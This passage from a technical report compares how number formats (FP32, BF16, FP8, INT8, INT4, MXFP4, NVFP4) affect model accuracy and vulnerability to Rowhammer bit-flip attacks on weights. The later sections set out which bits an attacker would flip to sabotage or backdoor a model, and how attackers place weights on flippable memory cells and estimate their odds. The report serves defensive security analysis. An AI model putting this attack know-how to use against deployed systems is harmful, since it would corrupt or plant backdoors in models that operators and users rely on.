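At four bits, the two smallest models lose a serious amount of accuracy, while the two larger ones show no visible loss. Xin and colleagues compared the official FP8 version of DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter R1 with an NVFP4 version made without retraining. Both scored 80.0% on AIME 2024, but the NVFP4 version scored 1.2 points lower on an easier mathematics test and half a point lower on graduate-level science.

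Below four bits, even medium-sized models lose noticeable accuracy. In *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 by training them on R1's answers. Averaged over five benchmarks, four-bit weights lowered the 32-billion-parameter model's score by 0.8 points and the 1.5-billion-parameter model's by 1.4. Three-bit weights lowered them by at least 3 and at least 10 points, respectively.

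### Most of the four-bit loss comes from activations

A model advertised as "four-bit" may have only its weights in four bits, or its activations too. Activations are harder to quantize because some are up to a hundred times larger than average and they change with every input. Blackwell chips multiply at full FP4 speed only when both have four bits, so many tests quantize both and report the combined accuracy loss.

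Several experiments separate the effect of quantizing weights from that of quantizing activations. The K2-Horizon developers made three NVFP4 versions of their 375-billion-parameter model, all with four-bit weights in the experts. The average score on three benchmarks fell by 0.74 points with four-bit activations and by 0.07 with eight-bit activations, but rose by 0.75 with 16-bit activations. They released the version with four-bit activations because it was faster.

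Frumkin and colleagues found the same pattern in the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the BF16 model scored 85.4% and the best version with MXFP4 weights and activations scored 79.6%. With six-bit activations and the weights still in MXFP4, the score rose to 85.7%. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the 32-billion-parameter model lost more than two points only when weights, activations and KV cache were all quantized to four bits. The 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models lost over ten points under the same treatment, even with the best method.

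The distinction between weights and activations matters for the security argument, which concerns weights because they sit in memory for weeks, while activations exist only for a moment. An operator who doesn't want floating-point weights in memory can store the weights in four bits and compute with 16-bit activations, losing around a point of accuracy in models of about seven billion parameters or more. Much of the alarming evidence about four-bit inference doesn't apply to that operator.

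### Reasoning, long texts and other hard cases

Averages over standard tests can hide losses on difficult tasks. When Liu and colleagues quantized everything to four bits, the 32-billion-parameter model lost nothing on GSM8K, 1.4 points on a harder mathematics set and 4.2 on AIME problems. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) compared BF16 and NVFP4 copies of Llama-3.1-8B on 200 questions per test, with five random seeds. The NVFP4 copy lost 3.8 points on GSM8K but only 1.3 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The paper concludes that a good result on one knowledge test is not enough to approve an FP4 model for mathematics or code.

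A likely reason is that reasoning models write thousands of words before they answer, so small errors can accumulate, as *ReSET* (2026) notes. Liu and colleagues also found that quantized models gain less from longer reasoning than BF16 models do. How a model was trained also seems to matter. With three-bit weights, QwQ-32B, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning, lost 15 points on AIME, while the distilled model of the same size lost 10. Small reasoning models fare worst. In *M2XFP* (2026), the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model lost 12 points with plain MXFP4.

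The methods differ more on long inputs. In *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?*, Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues (2025) tested five Llama and Qwen models on 9,700 examples. Most of the tasks involved finding facts or checking claims in texts of up to 128,000 tokens (word fragments). Both eight-bit methods lost less than one point on average. Two calibrated four-bit methods, AWQ and GPTQ, lost 1.8 and 2.7 points. NF4, a four-bit format that needs no calibration and is the default in popular software, lost 6.9 points.

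Results under NF4 varied widely around the average. On a multilingual retrieval task, Llama-3.1 70B lost 59 points under NF4, while Qwen-2.5 72B gained 0.6. Accuracy fell more in languages other than English. NF4 lowered it by 14 points in widely used languages and by 8.4 in rarer ones, whereas no four-bit method lowered English accuracy by more than 4.6 points.

Kurtić and colleagues had found much less damage on long texts, with INT4 keeping at least 98% of the BF16 score. Part of the disagreement probably comes from input length. Kurtić's team averaged over inputs from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, while Mekala and colleagues report mostly on inputs of 64,000 and above, where the losses grow. Kurtić's team also tuned their quantization carefully, while NF4 is what a user gets by accepting the defaults.

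Eight-bit quantization can also reduce accuracy. *OWL* (2025), which tests whether models recall books from short passages, found that eight-bit weights lowered Llama-3.1 70B's score on machine-translated passages by up to 25 points, although four-bit weights did little harm. Kurtić and colleagues also saw noticeable losses with plain INT8 in this model, and fixed them with SmoothQuant, a method that shifts outliers from the activations into the weights. Group size may explain why four bits did better in *OWL*. Common INT4 schemes have a scale for every 128 weights, but INT8 schemes often have only one per channel, so a single outlier affects more weights.

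Quantizing the KV cache can also reduce accuracy. *Fast 4-bit KV-Cache Decoding on Hopper GPUs Without FP4 Hardware* (2026) reports that an FP8 cache lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on a mathematics test from 71.2% to 1.6%, while the scores of two other models barely changed. Liu and colleagues traced a similar collapse in small Qwen-based models to enormous outliers in the biases of the layers that fill the cache. An operator can quantize the weights without quantizing the cache, so neither result is a reason to keep the weights at higher precision.

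Code generation holds up comparatively well under quantization. Kurtić and colleagues found that eight-bit models kept 99.9% of their score on programming tests and INT4 models kept 98.9%. *Is Quantization a Deal-breaker?* (2025) looked beyond correctness to the quality of code written by two families of programming models. Four-bit weights made the code slightly harder to maintain in models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, but had a negligible effect at 34 billion.

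Accuracy tests don't show whether a quantized model still behaves safely, for instance by refusing harmful requests. When Mekala and colleagues asked models to write biographies, Llama-3.1 70B gave no checkable facts in 29% of cases in BF16, 30% in FP8 and 52% in NF4. If rounding can change how often a model gives no checkable facts, it might also change how often it refuses harmful requests. An operator who relies on refusals should test them in the format that will be deployed.

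### Other reasons to keep floating point

Some operators keep floating point because quantizing takes work and a poor choice of calibration samples can spoil the result. Kurtić and colleagues could calibrate the smallest Llama on random tokens for INT8, but random tokens harmed INT4. Mixture-of-experts models need special care because an expert that the router seldom picks may receive too few samples to reveal its largest inputs. In the largest K2-Horizon model, each token reaches only 8 of 192 experts in a layer, so the developers sent every sample through every expert. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes calibrating on long agentic sequences because the model is intended for them.

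Operators can avoid much of this work. FP8 with round-to-nearest needs no sample inputs, and many developers now publish quantized versions they have already tested. Revalidation is harder to avoid, because the results for Llama-3.1 70B show that an operator can't infer the accuracy loss from another model of similar size, or from the same model on another task.

Fine-tuning justifies keeping a floating-point copy more than serving one. Training makes corrections too small for a four-bit code to represent, so even quantization-aware training keeps its gradients in high precision. But the operator can fine-tune the BF16 model on one machine, quantize it and deploy only the quantized version. If accuracy suffers, distillation can repair it. In the cases Xin and colleagues tried, this took between 0.3 and 6 billion tokens, far fewer than the original training required. But distillation needs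 the floating-point original as a teacher, which the public doesn't have for models such as DeepSeek-V4.

Operators may also want outputs that stay the same. Kurtić and colleagues gave BF16 and quantized models identical prompts and always took the most probable next word. On a standard measure of word overlap, the answers averaged 0.7 out of 1 for the two larger Llamas and 0.62 for the smallest. Similarity in meaning stayed at 0.95 or above. Quantizing a model already in service will therefore change its wording, which could break a system that compares outputs word for word. The quantized model is no less repeatable than the original, since the rounding happens once and the stored codes stay fixed.

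Finally, some layers are especially sensitive to rounding. The usual solution is to keep those layers in a wider format, which takes little extra memory in large mixture-of-experts models. In the largest K2-Horizon model, the experts hold 97% of the parameters. Converting only the experts to FP8 shrank the model from 706 to 364 GiB with no loss on three benchmarks. Converting attention and most other layers as well saved another 6 GiB but lost 0.9 points. The Beam model keeps its attention and dense layers in BF16 for similar reasons. The parameters left in wide formats are vulnerable to faults of their own, but they make up a small part of the model.

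A more general reply is that the memory saved can hold a better model. Liu and colleagues compared models that take up about 14.5 GB. Two 32-billion-parameter models with three-bit weights beat a 7-billion-parameter model in BF16 by around 17 points on a programming benchmark, even though they call three-bit weights risky. In the K2-Horizon family, the 7-billion-parameter model at four bits has a smaller file than the 3.7-billion-parameter model in BF16 but scores higher, 77.3 against 73.2. An operator who insists on BF16 with a fixed amount of memory may therefore get less accuracy. The reply fails if no larger model exists for the task, or if memory was never the constraint.

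### Where the loss exceeds the noise

Many of the differences above are too small to distinguish from random variation. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, and although Kurtić and colleagues sampled 20 answers to each, their scores still varied by four to nine points in either direction. The distilled 7-billion-parameter model scored 53.2% in BF16, 55.2% in INT8 and 50.9% in INT4, differences too small to separate from that variation.

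Apparent improvements give another estimate of the noise. The 32-billion-parameter K2-Horizon model scored up to 0.9 points higher in GGUF than in BF16. There is little reason to expect rounding to improve a model, so this gain is probably due to chance, which could also produce a loss of the same size. By that standard, eight-bit weights are usually indistinguishable from BF16, and so are four-bit weights in models of about 30 billion parameters or more, if the quantization method is good and the inputs are not extremely long.

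The losses in small models are too large and too consistent to be chance. Four-bit weights lowered the two smallest K2-Horizon models' average scores over seven benchmarks by five to seven points. The loss from full NVFP4 on school mathematics also looks real, because Frumkin and colleagues measured 2.7 points for Llama-3.1-8B and *Inference for Reasoning Models* measured 3.8. The accuracy case for floating point is therefore strongest for small models, for hard reasoning with four-bit activations, and for long or multilingual inputs when nobody has tested the particular model and method.

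Even in these cases, the evidence mostly favours eight bits over four, which is not enough to support the security argument. With eight-bit weights, the 3.7-billion-parameter K2-Horizon model lost 1.8 points and the 0.9-billion model lost 0.9, while the larger ones lost nothing. The security argument centres on FP32 image classifiers, and the results described earlier are mixed for these. ResNet-50 lost 0.01 points with weights of about four bits, but Huawei's object detectors lost at least a tenth of their score at eight. Accuracy may be a sound reason for an operator to keep such a classifier in floating point, but only a test of that classifier can establish this.

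## How far one flipped bit moves a weight in each format

The second premise of the security argument is that flipping one bit can change a floating-point weight far more than a quantized one. The format definitions are enough to test this premise, which is true for one bit in each FP32, BF16 or FP16 weight and mostly false for the other bits.

### The top exponent bit

A weight of 0.75, or 1.5 × 2⁻¹, has an exponent field of 126 in FP32. The top bit of the field is worth 128, so flipping it raises the field to 254 and the value to 1.5 × 2¹²⁷, about 2.55 × 10³⁸. BF16 gives the same result. In FP16, the exponent field has five bits and a bias of 15, so 0.75 is stored with a field of 14. The top bit is worth 16, and flipping it gives 1.5 × 2¹⁵, or 49,152. E5M2 has the same exponent field as FP16, so the result is the same. In E4M3, the flip raises the field from 6 to 14 and the value from 0.75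 to 192.

The top bit of an exponent field with E bits is worth 2^(E − 1). Flipping it from 0 to 1 multiplies the value by 2^(2^(E − 1)), and flipping it from 1 to 0 divides the value by the same factor, unless the value before or after the flip is zero, subnormal, infinite or NaN. The table applies this to four weights, ignoring any scale.

| Format | Factor | 0.75 becomes | 1.0 becomes | 4.0 becomes | 0 becomes |
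|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32, BF16 | 2¹²⁸ (3.4 × 10³⁸) | 2.55 × 10³⁸ | infinity | 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ | 2 |
| FP16, E5M2 | 65,536 | 49,152 | infinity | 0.00006 | 2 |
| E4M3 | 256 | 192 | 256 | 0.016 | 2 |

Flipping the top exponent bit turns a weight of exactly 1.0 into infinity in most of these formats, because the other exponent bits are already 1 and an exponent of all ones is reserved for special values. Weights between 1 and 2 become NaN for the same reason. E4M3 has no infinities, so 1.0 becomes 256, and only 1.875 becomes NaN. In BF16 and FP32, only weights equal to 1 or −1 become infinite, while smaller weights become very large but stay finite. Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2026) overgeneralize in *TFL*, an attack on language models, when they write that flipping this bit in either format leads to infinity.

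Flipping the top exponent bit of 4.0 makes it smaller because that bit is already 1. *Hawkeye* (2026), a paper on reproducing the arithmetic of graphics processors, gives the bias of a floating-point format with E exponent bits as 2^(E − 1) − 1, which is one less than the value of the top exponent bit. That bit is therefore 0 for every magnitude below 2 and 1 for every finite magnitude of 2 or more. Trained weights usually have magnitudes far below 2, so flipping the top exponent bit nearly always increases their magnitude.

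Zero is a special case because its exponent field is all zeros, which removes the leading 1 from the formula. The flip restores the leading 1, and the result is 2 in every format, even FP32. The flip therefore moves a weight that a developer has set to zero to shrink the network much less than it moves a weight of 0.0001, which becomes 3.4 × 10³⁴ in FP32.

The direction of a flip matters to an attacker because a given memory cell usually flips only one way. The top exponent bit of a weight below 2 in magnitude is 0, so the attacker can enlarge the weight through that bit only if the cell storing it flips from 0 to 1. About half of the flippable cells flip this way. On the memory that Guo and colleagues profiled, 2.74 million cells flipped from 0 to 1 and 2.75 million from 1 to 0. Abumandour and colleagues counted 10,113 and 9,975, respectively, in part of a server's memory.

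### The other bits of a floating-point weight

*RangeGuard* (Ko, Yeon and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for error correction in GPU memory, derives how much flipping each bit can change a BF16 weight. Flipping the sign bit turns x into −x, a change of twice the weight's size. Flipping a mantissa bit changes a normal value by at most half its size, because the mantissa bits add 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on to a leading 1, so the largest relative change is from 1 to 1.5. Even if all the mantissa bits flip together, the change is smaller than the weight. Flipping an exponent bit with place value n multiplies or divides the weight by 2ⁿ. The table gives these factors and applies them to 0.75.

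| BF16 bit | Flip from 0 to 1 | Flip from 1 to 0 | 0.75 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | × −1 | × −1 | −0.75 |
| Exponent bit worth 128 | × 2¹²⁸ | ÷ 2¹²⁸ | 2.55 × 10³⁸ |
| Exponent bit worth 64 | × 2⁶⁴ | ÷ 2⁶⁴ | 4.1 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Exponent bit worth 32 | × 2³² | ÷ 2³² | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Exponent bit worth 16 | × 65,536 | ÷ 65,536 | 0.00001 |
| Exponent bit worth 8 | × 256 | ÷ 256 | 0.003 |
| Exponent bit worth 4 | × 16 | ÷ 16 | 0.047 |
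| Exponent bit worth 2 | × 4 | ÷ 4 | 0.19 |
| Exponent bit worth 1 | × 2 | ÷ 2 | 1.5 |
| Top mantissa bit | adds up to a half | removes up to a third | 0.5 |

Flipping the exponent bit worth 64 changes a weight by a factor of 2⁶⁴, but it can only shrink a weight of ordinary size. For magnitudes from about 0.00003 up to 2, the exponent field starts with 0111, so flipping any of the bits worth 64, 32 or 16 moves the weight towards zero. *Functional Error Correction for Robust Neural Networks* (2020) observed this pattern in a trained FP32 network, where the second and third exponent bits were nearly always 1. It also found that 0-to-1 errors harmed the network more than 1-to-0 errors.

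The bias rule gives a stricter bound. A weight below 2 in magnitude has a top exponent bit of 0, and flipping any other bit leaves that bit at 0, so the result is also below 2. This holds for FP32, BF16, FP16 and unscaled FP8. Only one of the 32 bits in a typical FP32 weight can therefore move it outside the range from −2 to 2.

Flipping one of the remaining exponent bits can still make a small weight important. For instance, 0.001 has an exponent field of 117, or 01110101. Flipping the bit worth 8 multiplies the weight by 256 and gives 0.256, which might be among the larger weights in its layer. A flip in FP32 can therefore cause the medium-sized changes that a backdoor needs, as well as destructive ones. Guo and colleagues restrict their attack to medium-sized changes by discarding any flip that takes a weight outside its layer's range.

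### Integer codes

In an integer format, flipping bit k (counting from 0) raises or lowers the stored integer by 2ᵏ, and so the weight by 2ᵏ times the scale, whatever the weight's original value. The largest change comes from the top bit and is 128 times the scale in INT8 and 8 times the scale in INT4.

Suppose the largest weight in a tensor is 1.0. The INT8 scale is then 1/127, and 0.75 becomes the code 95, or 01011111. Flipping the top bit subtracts 128, so the code becomes −33 and the weight about −0.26. The INT4 scale is 1/7, and 0.75 becomes the code 5. Flipping the top bit changes the code to −3 and the weight to about −0.43. In FP32, flipping the top exponent bit changes 0.75 to about 2.55 × 10³⁸, a far larger change than the top-bit flip causes in either integer format.

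Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks*, show that one flipped bit can change a quantized network's answer even though the format limits how far the weight can move. Their toy network has four-bit weights, and its largest output weight is 1.0. Another output weight has the code −1 (1111 in binary), which decodes to about −0.14. Flipping one of its four bits changes the weight to 1.0, −0.71, −0.43 or −0.29. For one input, the flip to 1.0 changes the network's answer.

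Symmetric quantizers leave the most negative code unused, but a bit flip can produce it. In INT4, flipping the sign bit of code 0 gives −8, which decodes to −1.14 when the largest weight is 1.0. A flipped weight can exceed the largest original weight in magnitude by a seventh in INT4 and by less than 1% in INT8.

The largest weight in a group sets the scale, which limits how far a bit flip can move any weight in that group. In the earlier example of quantization error, a weight of 0.31 shared an INT8 scale with an outlier of 8.0 and was stored as the code 5. Flipping the top bit changes the code to −123 and the weight to −7.7. Without the outlier, the largest weight would be 0.75, and the same flip would move the 0.31 weight by only about 0.76. An outlier therefore makes rounding coarser and bit flips more damaging, and smaller blocks limit both effects.

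Storing an integer weight in fewer bits does not reduce the expected error from bit flips. *From Arithmetic to Logic* (Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues, 2026) considers the case where every stored bit flips independently with a small probability p. The expected squared change in a B-bit integer code is then about p × (4^B − 1)/3, which is 257 times smaller for four bits than for eight. The paper concludes that lower precision makes networks more resilient, but an INT4 code has a much larger scale than an INT8 code. The paper's own formula for quantized layers multiplies by the squared scale. When the largest weight is 1.0, this gives an expected squared change in the weight of about 1.35p for INT8 and 1.73p for INT4.

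The difference is greater if exactly one random bit of a weight flips. The flip then moves the weight by an average of 32 scales in INT8, or a quarter of the largest weight, and 3.75 scales in INT4, or just over half of the largest weight. *The Weight of a Bit* (2026), a study of faults in embedded models, also notes that one flip can move an INT4 weight across a substantial part of the format's range. Four-bit models usually have smaller blocks, so the largest weight is lower in many blocks, which partly offsets the larger relative move.

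The additive rule also applies to the 32-bit integers that many quantized image classifiers use for biases. Flipping bit k of such a bias moves it by 2ᵏ times its scale, as Abumandour and colleagues point out, so flipping the top bit moves it by about 2.1 billion times that scale. An integer format therefore limits the effect of a flip only if it has few bits.

### Floating-point codes that share a scale

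FP8 and FP4 codes have exponent bits, and flipping one multiplies the weight, as it does in FP32. But a shared scale limits the result, because it usually places the tensor's largest weight near the format's largest finite value, which is 448 in E4M3. A flip in a code therefore usually cannot produce a finite weight much larger than the tensor's largest.

If that largest weight is 1.0, the scale is 1/448 and 0.75 is stored as the code 320, which represents 0.71. The top exponent bit of 320 is already 1, so flipping it lowers the code to 1.25 and the weight to 0.003. The jump from 0.75 to 192 happens only when the scale is 1. The flip can multiply a weight by the full factor of 256 only if the weight's code is below 2, which means the weight is smaller than 1/224 of the tensor's largest. For example, a weight of 0.0033 has the code 1.5, and the flip raises the code to 384 and the weight to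 384/448, or 0.86.

NaN is the exception to this bound. In the encoding that Micikevicius and colleagues define, the code for 448 differs from NaN only in the last mantissa bit, which normally changes a weight the least when flipped. If the scale maps the largest weight exactly onto 448, flipping that bit turns the weight into NaN, and every sum that includes it also becomes NaN.

The four-bit codes of MXFP4 and NVFP4 have only eight magnitudes (0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6), so the bounds are easy to check by hand:

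- A sign flip moves a code by up to 12, from 6 to −6 or back.
- The top exponent bit moves it by at most 4.5, between 1.5 and 6.
- The lower exponent bit moves it by at most 3, between 3 and 6.
- The mantissa bit moves it by at most 2, between 4 and 6.

A single bit flip can move an FP4 weight by at most 12 times its scale. The largest move comes from flipping the sign bit, not an exponent bit, and equals twice the largest value in the block. Relative to the largest value, this is about double the worst case for INT8, where flipping the top bit moves a weight by about the largest value.

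### Damage per flip, share of bits and number of bits

How vulnerable a format is depends on the measure used. For an attacker who can choose the bit, the largest change a flip can cause matters most. For a single random flip, the share of bits that cause large changes matters more. The total number of such bits determines how often random errors will hit one over months of operation, and how many targets an attacker can try to line up with memory cells that can be flipped.

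The table compares the formats on all three counts for a weight of 0.02 in a tensor or block whose largest weight is 1.0. A large change here is one of at least 0.5.

| Format | 0.02 after the flip that moves it furthest | Bits that cause a large change | Such bits per billion weights of this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 6.8 × 10³⁶ | 1 of 32 | 1 billion |
| BF16 | 6.8 × 10³⁶ | 1 of 16 | 1 billion |
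| FP16 | 1,311 | 1 of 16 | 1 billion |
| E4M3, scaled | 0.32 | 0 of 8 | none |
| INT8 | −0.98 | 2 of 8 | 2 billion |
| INT4 | −1.14 | 2 of 4 | 2 billion |
| MXFP4 | 0.5 | 1 of 4 | 1 billion |
| NVFP4 | 0.33 | 0 of 4 | none |

One flipped bit can move a weight much farther in FP32 and BF16 than in the other formats. INT4 has the largest share of bits that cause a large change, and FP32 has a smaller share than any integer format. INT8 and INT4 have the most such bits because a flip in an integer format moves a small weight just as far as a large one. E4M3 and NVFP4 have none for the weight chosen here, but this depends on the weight. In E4M3, a weight of 0.0033 would have one.

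The ordering of the formats also depends on how large a change counts as dangerous. If the change must be many orders of magnitude, the integer and FP4 formats have no dangerous bits. In FP32, BF16 and FP16, only the top exponent bit qualifies in a weight of ordinary size. That is 1 bit in 32 in FP32 and 1 in 16 in the other two, so a random flip in a 16-bit weight is twice as likely to hit that bit as one in an FP32 weight.

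A random bit flip is twice as likely to hit the top exponent bit in BF16 as in FP32, because a BF16 weight has half as many bits. At a fixed error rate per bit, a BF16 model also receives half as many flips, so the expected number of top-exponent flips is the same in both formats. For example, a model with a billion weights has 32 billion bits in FP32 and 16 billion in BF16. At one error per 10 billion bits, the FP32 copy suffers 3.2 flips on average and the BF16 copy 1.6, but each averages 0.1 flips in a top exponent bit.

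*Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026), a study that injected one bit flip per trial into language models, found that the models recovered best from flips in quantized integers, followed by FP16, FP32 and BF16. It attributes BF16's poor result to its large exponent field. That explains why BF16 did worse than FP16, but FP32 has the same eight exponent bits as BF16. BF16 more likely did worse than FP32 because it has half as many bits in total, so a random flip is twice as likely to hit a top exponent bit.

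These counts don't directly measure harm to the model. In vision models, for instance, *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (2025) found that ten sign flips usually did more damage than ten flips of the top exponent bit, although a sign flip leaves the size of the weight unchanged.

### Flipped scales

The bounds for quantized weights assume that the flip lands in a code. A flip in the scale instead multiplies every weight that shares that scale by the same factor. In the earlier INT8 example, the scale was 0.005 and the code 59 stood for 0.295. If the scale is stored in FP32, flipping its top exponent bit multiplies it by 2¹²⁸, which raises the scale to 1.7 × 10³⁶ and the weight to 1.0 × 10³⁸.

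Flips from 1 to 0 are also more serious in a scale than in a weight, because dividing a channel's scale by 2⁶⁴ effectively deletes the whole channel rather than a single connection. In schemes with a zero point, flipping one of its bits shifts every weight in the group by the same amount.

Bacellar and colleagues calculate the chance that a random flip hits these shared numbers as their bits divided by all the bits in the group. They call such hits statistically unlikely, which is true for the large groups they have in mind. For a channel of 4,096 INT8 weights with one FP32 scale, the chance is 32/32,800, or about 0.1%. The chance is much higher in modern block formats. An MXFP4 block has 8 scale bits out of 136, or 6%, and an NVFP4 block has 8 out of 72, or 11%. Small blocks protect accuracy from outliers, but they also make a random flip more likely to hit a scale.

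In MXFP4, a block with a scale of 0.125, or 2⁻³, stores the exponent code 124. Flipping the code's top bit gives 252, which stands for 2¹²⁵, so the factor is again 2¹²⁸. A weight of 0.25 in that block becomes 8.5 × 10³⁷. A scale of 1 has the code 127, and the same flip produces 255, the code for NaN, which makes all 32 weights in the block NaN. Scales of 2 or more shrink by a factor of 2¹²⁸.

Each BF16 weight has its own bit that can multiply the weight by 2¹²⁸ when flipped, while in MXFP4 each block of 32 weights shares one such bit. These flips are rarer in MXFP4, but each one affects 32 weights, so at the same error rate per bit, the expected number of weights multiplied by 2¹²⁸ is about the same in both formats.

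NVFP4's block scale is an E4M3 number, so flipping its top exponent bit usually changes it by a factor of 256. The factor is larger if the scale is subnormal before or after the flip, for example when 2.25 becomes 0.002. The scaling rule in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* sets the scale for the whole tensor so that the largest block scale becomes 448, the E4M3 maximum. A flipped block scale that remains finite therefore cannot make any weight in its block larger than the largest weight in the tensor. The flip can enlarge weights by a factor of 256 or more only in blocks whose largest weight is below 1/224 of the tensor's largest. In all other blocks the top exponent bit is already 1, and flipping it makes the weights at least 256 times smaller.

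That limit does not cover two kinds of flip. The block that contains the tensor's largest weight has a scale of 448, so flipping the scale's last mantissa bit turns all 16 weights in the block into NaN. E4M3 also has a sign bit, although *UE5M3 FP4 Block Scaling for Stable Language Model Pretraining* (2026) notes that negative codes are unusable as scales. Flipping that bit reverses the sign of the whole block if the hardware reads it and does nothing otherwise. The limit also does not apply to the FP32 scale for the whole tensor, where flipping the top exponent bit multiplies every weight by 2¹²⁸.

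## Which bit flips real memory allows

The security argument assumes that attackers can flip the top exponent bit of a deployed weight. Whether they can depends on the memory chip, who else can run programs on the machine, and luck. Researchers have done it in ordinary desktop and server memory for years, and in the memory of some graphics cards since 2025. They have not yet done so in the high-bandwidth memory of data-centre accelerators, where the largest models run.

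### What the attacker needs

The attacker must run code on the machine that holds the weights, place the weights in memory cells that can be flipped, and produce flips that get past the memory's refresh and error-correction defences.

An attacker can run code on the machine without administrator rights. Abumandour and colleagues assume the attacker has an ordinary process running alongside the victim's. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) attack the memory of NVIDIA graphics cards and assume a user who can start programs on the card. That user may be another customer taking turns on a shared cloud GPU, or an untrusted program on a machine with a single owner. A shared research server gives outsiders this kind of access, but accelerators that a company reserves for its own model do not.

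Abumandour and colleagues found a reliable way to get a model's weights onto flippable cells, even though the operating system decides which memory each program receives and randomizes part of the layout every time a program starts. Their attacker looks for flippable cells in its own memory and then gets the operating system to reassign that memory to the victim. In about 16,500 trials on a Linux server, every prepared piece of memory went to the intended point in the victim's series of allocations, but randomization still affected which of the model's data landed there. The end-to-end attack took 24 to 32 seconds, compared with 66 to 96 seconds in earlier work.

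An attacker must flip a bit before its row is next refreshed. GDDR6, the memory in many graphics cards, refreshes each row every 32 milliseconds. In the tests by Lin and colleagues, the most sensitive cells flipped after about 12,300 activations of a neighbouring row, and their attack can make up to 110,000 activations between refreshes. Routine refresh alone therefore cannot prevent flips, and the memory depends on Target Row Refresh.

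### The chance of finding the right cell

An operating system assigns memory in whole pages, so a bit 100 bytes into its page also sits 100 bytes into whichever physical slot the page occupies. To flip that bit, the attacker needs a slot with a flippable cell at exactly that position. Abumandour and colleagues suppose that the attacker has searched m slots and that each cell is flippable with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that at least one slot will do is

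1 − (1 − p)^m ≈ mp

when mp is small. One gibibyte (GiB) has 262,144 slots of 4 KiB. At 0.01 flippable bits per million, the lowest rate in the paper, p is 10⁻⁸ and the chance is 0.0026, or about 1 in 380.

Attacks that need several exact bits fare much worse. If the r bits lie on separate pages, and the attacker divides the slots evenly among those pages, each bit has m/r chances and all r must succeed:

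(1 − (1 − p)^(m/r))^r ≈ (mp/r)^r

For 28 bits, the average that one white-box attack needs on a small image classifier, this comes to about 2 × 10⁻¹¹³.

Those figures are for memory with very few flippable bits. Abumandour and colleagues' own test machine, an Intel server with two Samsung DDR4 modules, had 3,740 times as many, or 37.4 per million bits. At that rate, 1 GiB contains about ten suitable slots for any given bit, so an attacker who needs a single exact flip will almost certainly find one.

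On such memory, the even split makes attacks with many flips look harder than they are. At the measured rate, the formula gives a probability of about 10⁻¹⁵ for 28 bits, because each bit may use only a twenty-eighth of the slots. But an attacker can consider every slot for every page, as the paper's own simulations allow, and the probability that all 28 bits can be matched to a slot is then above 99%. At 0.01 per million, the probability without the split is still only 10⁻⁷². Needing 28 flips instead of one therefore makes an attack much harder on good memory, but matters much less on bad memory.

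Requiring a particular flip direction reduces the odds further, since only about half of the flippable cells go from 0 to 1. At the low rate, this halves the chance for one exact bit to 0.0013. At the measured rate, the chance is still 99% for one bit and about 80% for 28 bits that each need a particular direction.

### What the number format changes

An attacker who only wants to wreck a model can target the top exponent bit of any weight, because flipping that bit almost always produces an enormous weight. A 4 KiB page has 1,024 such bits if it is filled with FP32 weights and 2,048 if it is filled with BF16 weights, so each slot offers that many chances instead of one. The table applies the formula to 1 GiB of searched memory.

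| Target | 0.01 per million, either direction | 0.01 per million, 0 to 1 only | 37.4 per million, 0 to 1 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| One exact bit | 0.26% | 0.13% | 99% |
| Any top exponent bit on an FP32 page | 93% | 74% | over 99.9% |
| Any top exponent bit on a BF16 page | 99.5% | 93% | over 99.9% |

An attacker targeting a floating-point model is likely to succeed even on memory with very few flippable cells. Random errors hit as many top exponent bits in FP32 as in BF16, but BF16 packs those bits twice as densely. An attacker who chooses where pages are placed can therefore expect twice as many flippable cells to line up with a top exponent bit in BF16. More pages of the same format don't increase that number, because the top exponent bits lie at the same positions on every page.

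INT8 has even more top bits per page (4,096), but flipping one changes a weight by at most about the largest weight in its group, so an attacker would need many such flips or a carefully chosen one. Abumandour and colleagues instead allow the flip to land anywhere in the few tensors that a quantized model keeps in wide formats. They calculate that if 0.01 bits per million are flippable, the chance of hitting one of those tensors is at least 94.8% in each of six image and speech classifiers.

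Backdoor attackers are closer to the exact-bit case because the flip has to change a particular weight by a suitable amount. If any one of several bits would suffice, and they lie at different positions on their pages, the chance that the memory allows a usable flip grows roughly in proportion to their number. A format with more such bits helps these attackers too, but they still depend far more than saboteurs on which bits the memory can flip.

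### Extra flips

The measured DDR4 rate gives an idea of the severity of the unintended flips that *ROBBIN* warned about. At 37.4 flippable cells per million, a 4 KiB page contains 1.2 on average. One memory row on Abumandour and colleagues' server spans eight pages, so it contains about ten.

Suppose all ten flippable cells in the row flip and the row is full of FP32 weights. One flip is intended. Each of the other nine has a 1 in 32 chance of hitting a top exponent bit and a roughly even chance of flipping it in the direction that enlarges the weight. The chance that at least one of them ruins the model is about 13%, or 25% for BF16 weights. These figures are rough because a given round of hammering may not flip every flippable cell in the row, and some of the row's pages may belong to other programs.

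A model in a wide number format is therefore easier to break but harder to alter without being noticed. Quantized weights tolerate more stray flips, except in their most significant bits. Lin and colleagues cite *Softhammer* (2025) for evidence that attackers can limit the damage from stray flips.

Extra flips are less of a problem for a saboteur, because they mostly add to the harm. The risk is that a flip lands outside the weights and crashes the program, which reveals the attack. This happened in fewer than 3% of Abumandour and colleagues' runs with 32 prepared pages.

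### The record on main memory and graphics cards

Researchers described Rowhammer in 2014. Lin and colleagues summarize how each generation of main memory since then has added defences that later attacks got past. In 2022, Blacksmith evaded Target Row Refresh on DDR4 and produced up to 550,000 flips per GiB. ZenHammer (2024) and Phoenix (2026) flipped bits in DDR5, the current generation, despite the error correction built into its chips.

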